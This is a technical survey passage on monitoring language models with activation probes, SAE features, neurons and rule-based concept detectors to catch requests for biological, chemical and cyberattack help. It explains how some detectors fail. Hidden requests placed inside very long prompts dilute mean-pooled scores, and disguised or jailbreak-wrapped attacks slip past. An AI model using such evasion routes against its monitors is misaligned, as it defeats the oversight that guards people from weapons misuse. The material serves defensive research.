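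Anthropic's 2025 study of low-compute detectors used about 70,000 synthetic training prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. Claude 3.5 models generated the prompts from a rulebook. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then tested the detectors on two groups of restricted prompts. About 4,000 came from a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, disguised with techniques that included some absent from the training data. Another 2,500 came from red-teamers, whom Anthropic had invited to attack an earlier system. The researchers kept only the red-teamers' prompts whose answers an output filter had flagged as harmful, so the test data lacks attacks whose harmful answers the filter missed. The innocent test data includes OR-Bench, a public collection with many harmless requests that look harmful.

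The same study shows that testing detectors only on data similar to their training set can lead a developer to undervalue some of them. Some detectors were made by retraining only the last layers of the guarded model, while others were fully retrained models. On held-out data similar to the training set, the partly retrained detectors had a clearly higher loss than fully retrained ones that did equally well on the new sources.

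In Anthropic's next probe study, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also kept all work by some red-teamers out of the training data. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from these red-teamers, so it could not benefit from having been trained on their habits.

He and colleagues trained on chemical requests they had generated and tested on examples from other sources. The 895 restricted test examples come from Anthropic's red-teaming. The main innocent set has 3,127 examples. Of these, 895 are real chemistry questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest come from science exams and chemistry datasets. To find the WildChat questions, they searched for more than 80 chemistry terms, had a Claude model confirm that each candidate was harmless, and then inspected the candidates by hand.

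Google's set for cyberattacks has the most elaborate division. Validation examples are those a developer uses to choose settings such as the threshold.

| Kind of example | Label | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Innocent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Innocent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard negatives with several turns | Innocent | Yes | No | Yes |
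| Ordinary coding requests in very long prompts | Innocent | No | No | Yes |
| Short attack requests | Restricted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Restricted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Restricted | No | No | Yes |
| Attack requests in known jailbreaks | Restricted | No | No | Yes |
| Attack requests that Gemini rewrote as stories | Restricted | No | No | Yes |

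Even a row with "Yes" in every column can involve different sources. The ordinary traffic for training came from one Google product, and the ordinary traffic for validation and testing came from another. None of the ordinary validation prompts were about programming, but all of the ordinary test prompts were. Kramár and colleagues split the prompts this way to avoid setting the threshold on the same kind of data they used for the final test.

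Rewriting an attack as a story can remove what made the request harmful, so an automated grader confirmed that Gemini's response to each story was still harmful.

Kramár and colleagues list a small training set of 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks with several turns. They give no separate count for the hard negatives. A probe may not need many more examples, as long as they are varied. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on only about a quarter of their exchanges and found that adding more did not help.

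Training data can easily leak into a test, as it did with the long prompts. Google's researchers built these by placing a short request among large amounts of computer code, often for a total of more than 900,000 tokens. Of 2,147 long attack prompts, 1,711 contained a request that matched one in the training data. These prompts looked new as a whole, but the probe had already been trained on the requests inside them. Removing these prompts left 436 for a clean test.

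### When the source gives away the label

If the restricted examples come from a public list of harmful requests and the innocent ones from a public list of everyday instructions, a probe can learn to tell the lists apart without learning anything about harm. Different people wrote the two lists for different purposes, so their entries also differ in length, phrasing and format.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem in *False Sense of Security* with a word-count baseline. They paired public collections of harmful and innocent prompts, trained probes on 80% of each mixture and tested them on the rest, with accuracy above 98%. They then used the same mixtures to train a naive Bayes classifier, which uses no activations. It counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in the harmful and innocent prompts. If "how to" is ten times as common in the harmful prompts, each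 occurrence in a new prompt multiplies the odds of "harmful" by ten. This classifier was usually more than 95% accurate.

The result shows that a high score on such a test is no evidence that a probe detects anything deeper than word counts, though it doesn't prove that the probes relied on word counts too. When Wang and colleagues tried two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, probes on seven models recognised between 0% and 43% of them. When asked directly, three of the models correctly classified at least 96% of the prompts in each collection tested. The probes had therefore learned something other than harmfulness, even though the models could recognise it.

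Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier and concluded that the weakness is inherent in probing. But they trained every probe on mixtures with the same flaw, so their experiments don't establish this. Matched examples might have produced a better probe from the same activations.

The simplest precaution is to collect examples with both labels from each source. Google's attacks and short hard negatives both came from cybersecurity experts, which makes it harder for a probe to separate them by origin. A developer can also test a simple classifier based on word frequencies on every dataset before training a probe. This baseline will usually beat guessing because some words do indicate restricted content, but if it scores close to the probe, the test is too easy.

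The source of the innocent test examples can change a result greatly, even when the training examples are matched. He and colleagues compared the same 895 restricted examples with each innocent source. Their probe for Llama-3.1-8B had a log-space AUROC of 0.999 against school and college exam questions, but only 0.68 against chemistry questions that real people had asked ChatGPT.

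## Reading the activations and turning them into one score

A linear probe scores each token, but a developer needs one decision about the whole prompt or answer. The rule for combining the scores has a large effect. In Google's tests on very long prompts, a linear probe missed 99.13% of attacks with a plain average and 1.73% with a moving average.

Let z_t = w·x_t + b be the score of token t before the sigmoid. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so the detector in the examples below raises an alarm for scores above 0. Consider two invented prompts of 10,000 tokens each. The first contains a hidden restricted request, in which 20 adjacent tokens score +6, and all its other tokens score −2. The second is an innocent history essay in which one token, from the name of a nerve agent, scores +8 and all the others score −2. A good rule should flag the request but not the essay.

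### The mean

The simplest rule averages the scores of all T tokens:

score = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_T) / T

For a linear probe, averaging the per-token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation vector, so a developer can reduce each training text to a single vector before fitting.

The mean score is (20 × 6 − 9,980 × 2)/10,000 = −1.98 for the hidden request and −2.00 for the essay. Both are below the threshold of 0, so the essay is correctly left unflagged but the request is missed. With these token scores, the mean exceeds 0 only if restricted tokens make up more than a quarter of the text, so an attacker could avoid detection by pasting in a long document.

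### The exponential moving average

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed the exponential moving average (EMA) as a remedy. It goes through the text in order and mixes each new score with the average so far:

E_t = α z_t + (1 − α) E_(t−1), starting from E_0 = 0

The final score is the highest value E_t reaches. They set α to 0.5 and averaged the probabilities after the sigmoid, while Kramár and colleagues averaged the raw scores, as this example does. E_t is −2 when the hidden request begins. It rises to 2, 4 and 5 over the first three restricted tokens and then approaches 6, so the detector catches the request.

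However, the single token in the essay raises the average to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3, which causes a false alarm. A slower average with α = 0.1 avoids this, because the token raises it only to −1, while the request still raises it to 5. He and colleagues compared four values of α from 0.1 to 0.7 and found that 0.1 worked best for both biology and chemistry. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found 0.5 best in early experiments on other data, so a developer should tune α.

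An EMA probe is trained like a mean probe, with its weights fitted to averages over whole texts. The detector then applies those weights to single tokens, whose activations vary much more, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues needed a strong penalty on large weights.

### Attention probes

An attention probe learns which tokens should count. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, a small neural network first converts each activation vector x_t into a shorter vector y_t. This network has two layers of 100 units, so the probe is not limited to a flat boundary. The probe then has several heads, each with two learned vectors. The vector q sets a token's weight and v sets its score. The result for one head is a weighted average:

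score = Σ_t exp(q·y_t)(v·y_t) / Σ_t exp(q·y_t)

Here Σ_t means the sum over all tokens. The probe adds up the results of its heads.

Suppose a head gives each token of a hidden 20-token request 20 times the weight of any other token. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the request gets 400/(400 + 180), or 69%, of the total weight, and the score is 3.5. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the request gets only 400/(400 + 9,980), or 4%, and the score is −1.7. An attention probe that does well on short prompts can therefore fail on long ones.

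At Google, an attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 87.88% of the long attacks and flagged 0.0% of the long innocent prompts. The probe therefore raised too few alarms on long inputs, although Kramár and colleagues, who report these results, write that attention weighting causes too many.

The softmax probe is a simpler relative that weights each token by exp(z_t), so tokens with higher scores count more. A token at +6 has almost 3,000 times the weight of one at −2. The hidden request scores 4.9, but unfortunately so does the essay, because its one high-scoring token has 22,000 times the weight of any other.

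Attention probes take little compute to run, even as the text grows. For each head, the software can keep running totals for the fraction's numerator and denominator, so it doesn't have to recompute all the weights when a new token arrives.

### Maximums and rolling windows

MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, replaces the weighted average with a maximum. With h numbering the heads, the formula is:

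score = Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t)

Each head picks its highest-scoring token, so extra innocent text cannot dilute the result. With one head, the hidden request scores 6. But the essay scores 8, and each additional token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one innocent token in a million had an extreme score by accident, a 500-token prompt would contain at least one such token about 0.05% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

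The maximum of rolling attention means is a compromise. It computes the attention average over each window of 10 adjacent tokens and takes the highest result:

score = max_t [ Σ_j exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j) ], where j runs from t − 9 to t

The best window in the first prompt contains only restricted tokens, so it scores 6 however long the prompt is. In the essay, a window containing the nerve agent's name scores (8 − 9 × 2)/10 = −1 if all its tokens have equal weight, which doesn't trigger the detector. This result depends on the learned weights. If a head gave the name 20 times the weight of each neighbouring token, the window would score 4.9 and the essay would trigger the detector.

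Windows can also miss very short disclosures. With equal weights, a three-token password scoring +6 on each token would give a window score of 0.4, just enough to trigger an alarm, but a two-token password would give −0.4.

### Results on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues compared these designs on their long prompts. The weighted error in the table also covers their short prompts, conversations and jailbreaks. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

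| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long innocent prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention means (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The EMA almost eliminated misses, but it produced so many false alarms that its overall error was higher than the plain mean's. It flagged 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. MultiMax had the same problem to a lesser degree, although a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of the long innocent prompts. The rolling probe kept both misses and false alarms low.

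The gap between the linear probe's weighted error of 6.18% and the rolling probe's 2.64% probably overstates the benefit of the rolling window. The rolling probe also includes the small neural network, which the linear probe lacks. Kramár and colleagues report that their linear probe did badly on 12 public datasets, with a median AUROC of 0.814 against 0.944 for an ordinary logistic regression. They attribute this to training settings that suit larger probes. The plain attention probe, with a weighted error of 3.53%, is a fairer comparison.

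The probe trained on long prompts had the lowest error, but training it took 22 times as much compute. If an activation vector has 4,000 numbers of two bytes each, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 8 gigabytes. The full training set did not fit into the memory of Google's processors, so the software had to keep moving data in and out. The rolling probe's error was nearly as low, and it was trained only on short prompts.

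Kramár and colleagues also tried training a probe with one rule and scoring it with another. An attention probe scored with MultiMax flagged 43.97% of the long innocent prompts, compared with 7.76% for a probe trained with MultiMax. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar effect in smaller experiments, where probes fitted to the last token of a text lost up to 0.10 in AUROC when scored by the maximum over all tokens. The effect depends on the size of the mismatch. Google's rolling probe had a slightly lower weighted error, 2.50%, when scored with MultiMax, but with much wider error bars.

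### Training a probe to wait for the harm

Pooling does not solve the problem of the harmless opening, in which an exchange-level label marks innocent early text as restricted. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training loss to deal with it. Their probe first takes the plain mean of the last 16 token scores:

m_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

The best window in the hidden request scores 6, and the best in the essay scores (8 − 15 × 2)/16 = −1.4. The probe then turns each window mean into a probability, p_t = sigmoid(m_t), and computes the usual loss, loss_t, against the label of the whole exchange. The total loss is a weighted sum over positions:

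loss = Σ_t u_t × loss_t, with u_t = exp(m_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(m_s/τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Anthropic used τ = 1.

Suppose a restricted exchange has only two windows, a harmless opening that scores −3 and a dangerous passage that scores +3. The loss at the opening is 3.05, because the probe scores it as harmless while the label is "restricted". With equal weights, the opening would contribute 1.52 to the total loss, and training would push its score up. With the new weights, the opening counts for only 0.25% and contributes 0.008, so the probe can score it as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss.

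If the exchange is harmless, the window scoring +3 is a mistake. It has a loss of 3.05 and 99.75% of the weight, so training strongly corrects it. This suits a detector that stops an answer at its first alarm, since one confident mistake can block harmless text. Weighting each window by the absolute value of its score would not work, because the opening would get as much weight as the dangerous passage.

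Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token mean. It needs to store only one number between tokens, instead of the last 16 scores.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested each part on their held-out red-team exchanges, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Attacks succeeded most often when the researchers removed both the smoothing and the loss weighting. Either one alone helped, and using both worked best. Windows of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. Most of these results appear only in charts, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

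They also tried a loss based on the highest probability so far:

P_t = max(p_1, p_2, …, p_t)

This matches how a deployed detector works, because later text cannot undo an alarm. But then only the highest-scoring position receives a training signal, which can make the probe harder to train. Another version began training with p_t and gradually moved to P_t. Both versions did worse than the weighted loss.

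Labelling every sentence is an alternative to using a special loss, but it takes more work. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a test set in which annotators judge an answer after each added sentence to find where it first becomes unsafe. It also reports many errors in an earlier dataset in which individual tokens were labelled automatically.

Smoothing delays the alarm slightly. In the example, the 10-token mean rises above 0 at the third restricted token and the 16-token mean at the fifth. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 tokens at a 1% false alarm rate for its own detector, which needs only one token above the threshold. A competing detector that needs two unsafe tokens in a row had a delay of 17 tokens. The detectors differ in other ways too, so the two-token rule may explain only part of the gap.

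### Requiring several windows

He and colleagues argue that the softmax-weighted loss still depends too much on a few high scores, which leads to false alarms on technical terms. Their design keeps the 16-token means but averages the K highest, with K = 8:

score = (sum of the K highest m_t) / K

Training applies the usual loss to this one score, so the loss is low when a restricted text has eight high-scoring windows and when even the eight highest windows in an innocent text score low. In the first prompt, the five windows entirely within the request each score 6. The next three highest score 5.5, 5.5 and 5, so the average of the eight is 5.75. The essay scores −1.4.

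The formula from He and colleagues allows the eight windows to overlap. A token can appear in 16 windows, so a single token scoring +40 among tokens scoring −2 would raise all 16 windows to 0.6 and set off the alarm. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence. Part of the rule's benefit may come from spreading the training signal over several windows.

He and colleagues add a penalty on uneven scores, which applies only to innocent exchanges. It gives each window a weight g_t = sigmoid(m_t/2) and measures the weighted variance:

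penalty = Σ_t g_t (m_t − μ)² / Σ_t g_t, where μ = Σ_t g_t m_t / Σ_t g_t

Three windows at −2 have no variance, so there is no penalty. If one of them rises to +4, the penalty is about 8.5, which is multiplied by 0.01 and adds 0.085 to the loss. Restricted exchanges are exempt because their harmful passages may be far apart. Applying the penalty to all exchanges usually made results worse.

The full method achieved a 35.55% relative gain in TPR over strong streaming probes at an FPR of 1% on biology. The table shows how much each part contributed to the log-space AUROC on the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B.

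| Training method | Without the variance penalty | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 0.654 | 0.690 |
| Mean of the 8 highest windows | 0.788 | 0.822 |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging several windows. On chemistry, the full method raised the same model's score only from 0.789 to 0.817. That gain is about as large as the variation between training runs, although the other two models also improved.

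### Reading a single position

A developer can avoid pooling by reading only the last token, but the last-token probe was consistently weak in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The last token of a prompt is often punctuation or a formatting marker, and nothing in particular causes the model to collect evidence of danger there.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added an instruction after the prompt asking the model to decide whether the conversation contained harmful biological information, so that the activations at the instruction's last token would be more likely to reflect that decision. A probe reading those activations, called a suffix probe, performed about as well as the EMA probe but required more computation because the model had to process the extra tokens. They put this overhead at 3% of the guarded model's computation.

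David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of the instruction helps. They used 13 sets of attacks and ordinary conversations, always testing the probe on a set it had not seen in training. Asking the model to classify the input raised the AUROC by up to about 4 percentage points. Off-topic text did not help with Llama but helped somewhat with Gemma. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining either, let the probe rank the prompts about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". Naming the real classes helped only at strict thresholds.

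The software adds the instruction to a temporary copy of the model's working memory, reads the activations and discards the copy so that the instruction doesn't affect the answer. David and Fomin used a 29-token instruction.

The method also works with pooling. In Gemma, adding a suffix raised AUROC by an average of 4.5 points for a MultiMax probe and 1.7 points for an attention probe. The gains were below 1 point in Qwen, where the probes already scored about 95% without a suffix.

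### Which activations to read

Each layer produces three vectors per token: the attention output, the MLP output, and the running sum in the residual stream. Most probes read the residual stream. He et al. compared the three for their Top-K probe, using all layers each time. The table shows how many percentage points of log-space AUROC the probe gains when it reads the best alternative instead of the residual stream.

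| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 (attention) | 12.0 (MLP) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 (MLP) | 6.6 (MLP) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.4 (attention) | 10.9 (MLP) |

He and colleagues conclude that the residual stream consistently does worst, but their own figures contain an exception. For Llama on biology, attention outputs beat the residual stream by 1.5 points and MLP outputs by up to 3.5, so the residual stream came second.

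There are two possible reasons why the separate attention and MLP outputs work better than the residual stream, which adds them together. A probe that reads the residual stream at every layer could subtract one layer from the next to recover what each layer added, but it could not separate the attention output from the MLP output. The residual vectors of neighbouring layers are also very similar, because each contains everything that came before, and this may make it harder for training to find the small differences that matter. He et al. do not test these explanations.

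The evidence favours using all layers. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations of every layer into one vector, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. The extra arithmetic is small. They calculate about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes an alternative to joining the layers. Its probes first combine the tokens within each layer and then learn how much weight to give each layer, which keeps the final vector short.

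Reading all layers mainly makes training harder to organise. A developer who reads one layer can save the activations to disk and reuse them for hundreds of experiments, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. Activations from all layers take up so much space that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it faster to rerun the language model during training and fit several probes at once.

If a probe can practically read only one layer, the middle and later layers are the best candidates. Kramár and colleagues used the middle layer of Gemini, and David and Fomin read a layer about two-thirds of the way up. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes still worked well all the way up to the last layer.

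The best layer to read may also depend on the model's training. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) measured accuracy at each layer across 14 kinds of harm. Later layers did better in models trained to follow instructions, but a base model without that training showed no such trend. A developer who retrains the guarded model should therefore check again which layer works best.

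### Random seeds and automated search

Probe training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest error on the validation data. Its weighted test error was on average 0.8 percentage points lower than the median seed's, but the typical design improved by only 0.3 points. For one design, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median.

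The choice of probe design mattered much more than the choice of seed. With median seeds, the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean linear probe. That gap is 13 times as large as the typical gain from choosing a seed.

Seeds still affect how far a comparison can be trusted. Kramár and colleagues simulated repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the best of 100 seeds. The rolling probe beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of the repetitions. But it beat the best probe from an automated search in only 51%, so which of those two ranks higher is essentially chance.

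A method that takes less compute is to average several probes instead of picking one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains its attention probe with three seeds and averages their scores. This avoids relying on the validation data to find a seed that happens to work well, and running three small probes takes little compute.

The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. An early success was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final design scales each token's features by learned gates and keeps the highest and lowest values of each feature across the text. Its weighted test error was 2.53%, and it missed 4.76% of the long attacks.

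Those results call for some caution, partly because the search used long prompts to judge its candidates. It didn't train on them, but the final design still had an advantage on long prompts over an ordinary short-prompt probe. The error also fell less on the test data than on the data that guided the search. Kramár and colleagues think part of the apparent progress came from lucky random seeds, and they began testing each candidate with several seeds.

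### Choosing a design

The best design depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, attention, softmax and mean probes did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. On the same data, with texts of about 300 tokens, the method from He and colleagues trailed the best older probe by up to 1.4 points. It did better than the older probes on exchanges about weapons, which averaged about 3,000 tokens.

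Google's selected probe did not score highest in every test either. He et al. built their own version of it for Llama and tested it on a private set of biology conversations. Its log-space AUROC was 0.20, compared with 0.68 for their method and 0.54 for a softmax probe. With Gemma and another biology set, the rolling probe scored higher, 0.97 to 0.95. He et al. designed a competing method, but their results show that a ranking from one company's data may not hold on another's.

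For restricted passages in long prompts or answers, the evidence favours averaging over windows of 10 to 16 tokens, then taking the highest average or the mean of the highest few. Developers should train the probe with the scoring rule they will use, or one close to it. If each exchange has only one label, the softmax-weighted loss and the Top-K loss are reasonable starting points. An attention probe is a good choice for short texts that resemble the training data. Very short secrets need a shorter window or a different kind of check.

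Reading all layers makes sense where the software allows it, as does trying MLP and attention outputs alongside the residual stream. A few seeds are enough for early comparisons. The validation data should include long attacks, which can reveal missed detections when scores are averaged, and long innocent prompts, which can reveal false alarms when the maximum score is used.

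## Concept detectors that need few or no labelled examples

A concept detector monitors a part of the model's internal activity that researchers have already linked to a concept, and raises an alarm when that part becomes active. A trained probe needs new labelled examples for each kind of restricted knowledge, but if a model already has a feature for nerve agents, a developer could monitor it without first writing thousands of matched requests. The feature can be a single neuron or come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A rule can also combine several concepts to make the alarm more specific.

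### Sparse autoencoder features

An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as a few active features. Its encoder computes the strength of feature i:

f_i = max(0, w_i·x + b_i)

This is almost the formula of a linear probe, except that negative results become 0 and there is no sigmoid. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from a constant vector c and one fixed vector d_i for each feature:

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i

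Training uses ordinary text without labels and minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalises active features, so most of them stay at 0.

For the vector x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), a feature with w = (0.5, −1.0, 0.4) and b = −1.0 has a strength of 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. For x = (0.5, 1.0, 0.5), the sum is negative (−1.55), so the feature is inactive. In effect, each feature is a linear probe fitted without anyone choosing what it should detect.

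Newer SAEs replace the penalty with other ways of keeping most features inactive, such as leaving only the K strongest active. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used one with about 131,000 features, of which about 114 are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many such features from a very small, single-layer language model.

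### Finding and naming the right feature

Nobody chooses the features, so what each one means has to be worked out afterwards. Usually a language model does this by reading passages in which the feature is active, with the relevant words marked, and writing a short description. In an example from EleutherAI, a research group, the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", so a good description would be "English idioms".

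A developer with no labelled examples can search these descriptions for the restricted subject. With a few examples, the developer can rank features by how much their average strength differs between restricted and innocent texts. For example, a feature that averages 3.0 on ten restricted prompts and 0.2 on ten innocent ones has a difference of 2.8. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked features this way, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

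Searching for features by their descriptions is risky because the descriptions can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues examined one feature that separated texts about Italy from other texts with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search for "Italy" would have missed it.

A feature can also have a correct description but miss some of the cases the description covers. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase. A developer who trusted the description "mentions of living rooms" would have had a detector that worked mainly in English.

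### Features against ordinary probes

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic published an early test on dangerous knowledge, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, using either SAE features or raw activations. Both versions needed labelled prompts. On artificial prompts, the features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better, if the classifier used each feature's highest value across the prompt. Raw activations did slightly better on a set called "human".

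The features had a clearer advantage over raw activations on artificial prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages or encoded, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. Also, when a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia was written in text-message spelling, the raw-activation classifier changed its label, while the feature classifier still labelled it harmless. The SAE's training text contained extra biology, which gave the features some help.

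Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with 113 datasets on subjects from grammar to news headlines. They tested whether adding SAE features helps a developer who already has five ordinary probing methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured it on separate test data. With plenty of training data, SAE features had the best validation score on 14 datasets, and adding them to the options slightly lowered the average test score.

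Features gave no gain on average at any training size from 2 to 1,024 examples. The researchers had expected them to help more when labels are scarce, since a few meaningful features should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. Features also did not help when labels were unbalanced or partly wrong, and they often did worse than logistic regression when test texts differed from training texts, for example in language.

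That last result seems to conflict with Anthropic's on translated prompts. The extra biology in the SAE's training may explain part of the difference, and so may the way each study combined tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token in their main tests. When they later took each feature's highest value across the text, on 60 of the datasets, SAE features beat last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when SAE features also had to beat attention probes, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing them with weak probes.

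Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs performed slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. They also mention that another group got a favourable result for SAEs on safety datasets, but that group compared SAE features from many tokens with ordinary probes that read only one token.

These comparisons give both methods the same labels, so they don't rule out using a feature when there are no labels. A developer without labels could also describe the restricted subject to a language model and ask whether a text contains it. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that this kind of prompting is a reasonable baseline when compute is not limited, but that activation probes could do substantially better with enough training data.

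SAE features are more useful for showing what a classifier has learned. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that their classifier treated instructions about academic formatting, such as a required word count, as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless, because such instructions occurred mostly in the harmless prompts of their artificial data. A developer who finds a flaw like this could fix the data before training a probe. Ordinary probes can reveal some of these flaws too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished AI-written from human text mainly by punctuation, and they got the same clue by running a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens and checking where it scored highest. However, SAE features can separate several causes that a single probe combines into one score.

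### Single neurons

An SAE takes effort to train, and running all 131,000 features on vectors of 3,584 numbers adds about 0.9 billion operations per token. A model's own neurons are already there, and the model computes their activations anyway. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two parts:

a = silu(g·x) × (u·x)

Here g and u are fixed lists of weights, and silu(z) = z × sigmoid(z). The term silu(g·x) acts as a gate because it is close to 0 when g·x is strongly negative. The activation a scales the neuron's fixed output vector. To use the neuron as a detector, the developer only has to compare a with a threshold.

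Researchers long considered neurons too hard to interpret to use as concept detectors. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons, even when it kept only the most active neurons. But more recently, Arora and colleagues found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neurons can be described concisely and their activity predicted. Some neurons still have more than one role, such as one for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

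An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), identified about 5% of neurons as "safety neurons" and used them to detect unsafe answers before the model wrote them.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons in open-weight models as detectors of harmful text, without training anything on labelled examples. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most, an automatic description of the neuron, and a readout of what its output vector contributes to the model's answer.

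The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This result is useful to a developer who has no labelled examples yet, but it doesn't support replacing a trained probe with neurons.

The readout matters because a neuron's description may cover only what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that the automatic description of the neuron that adds the word "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel writer did not mention John. The neuron also adds "John" through negative activations, which a detector that checks only for high positive values would miss. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

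### Rules over several concepts

A feature or neuron for a subject usually detects only the topic, but combining concepts can make a detector more specific. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained a small decision tree on three features that respond to dangerous pathogens, airborne spread, and keeping a pathogen viable. The tree was easy to read, but decision trees were less accurate than logistic regression on the same features.

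In *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), people write the rules instead. Each rule uses AND and OR to combine concepts from a set of 23 "cognitive elements", such as creating content, threatening someone or mentioning taxes. The rule for tax scams, for example, requires both a threat and a mention of taxes.

GAVEL still needs labelled data, but for elements instead of whole categories of misuse. A language model wrote about 300 short texts for each element, or about 6,900 in total. The researchers then told the guarded model to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They trained a small recurrent network on these activations to read five-token segments and output a probability for each element. Once an element's probability passes its threshold, the element normally counts as present for the rest of the conversation.

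A developer can then write a new rule from existing elements without retraining the network. A subject that the elements don't cover, such as nerve agents, would need new texts and retraining. Rozenfeld and colleagues provide a tool that uses language models to write the texts and the rules.

### One rule by hand

GAVEL's rule for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up information or opening malicious links, is:

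create content AND (click/enter OR provide/give OR personal information)

"Click/enter" and "provide/give" refer to instructions to do those things. The table applies the rule to three invented requests, with a threshold of 0.5 for every element.

| Element | Fake bank email | Poem about a river | Museum newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create content | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Click/enter | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
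| Provide/give | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Personal information | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Rule | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

The bank email has all four elements, so the rule is true. The poem has only the first, so the part in brackets is false. The newsletter is harmless, but it asks readers to click a link to book tickets, which is enough to trigger the rule.

The developer can see which element caused the mistake and change the rule to

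create content AND personal information AND (click/enter OR provide/give)

This still catches the bank email and no longer flags the newsletter. But it would miss a phishing message that only persuades someone to open a malicious link.

Choosing how long the detector keeps each element in memory involves a similar trade-off. If a user asks for a poem and later asks how to change a font, the answer "click Settings" could complete the original rule, even though the requests are unrelated. A shorter memory would prevent this, but the detector might then miss a romance scam that builds trust over many messages.

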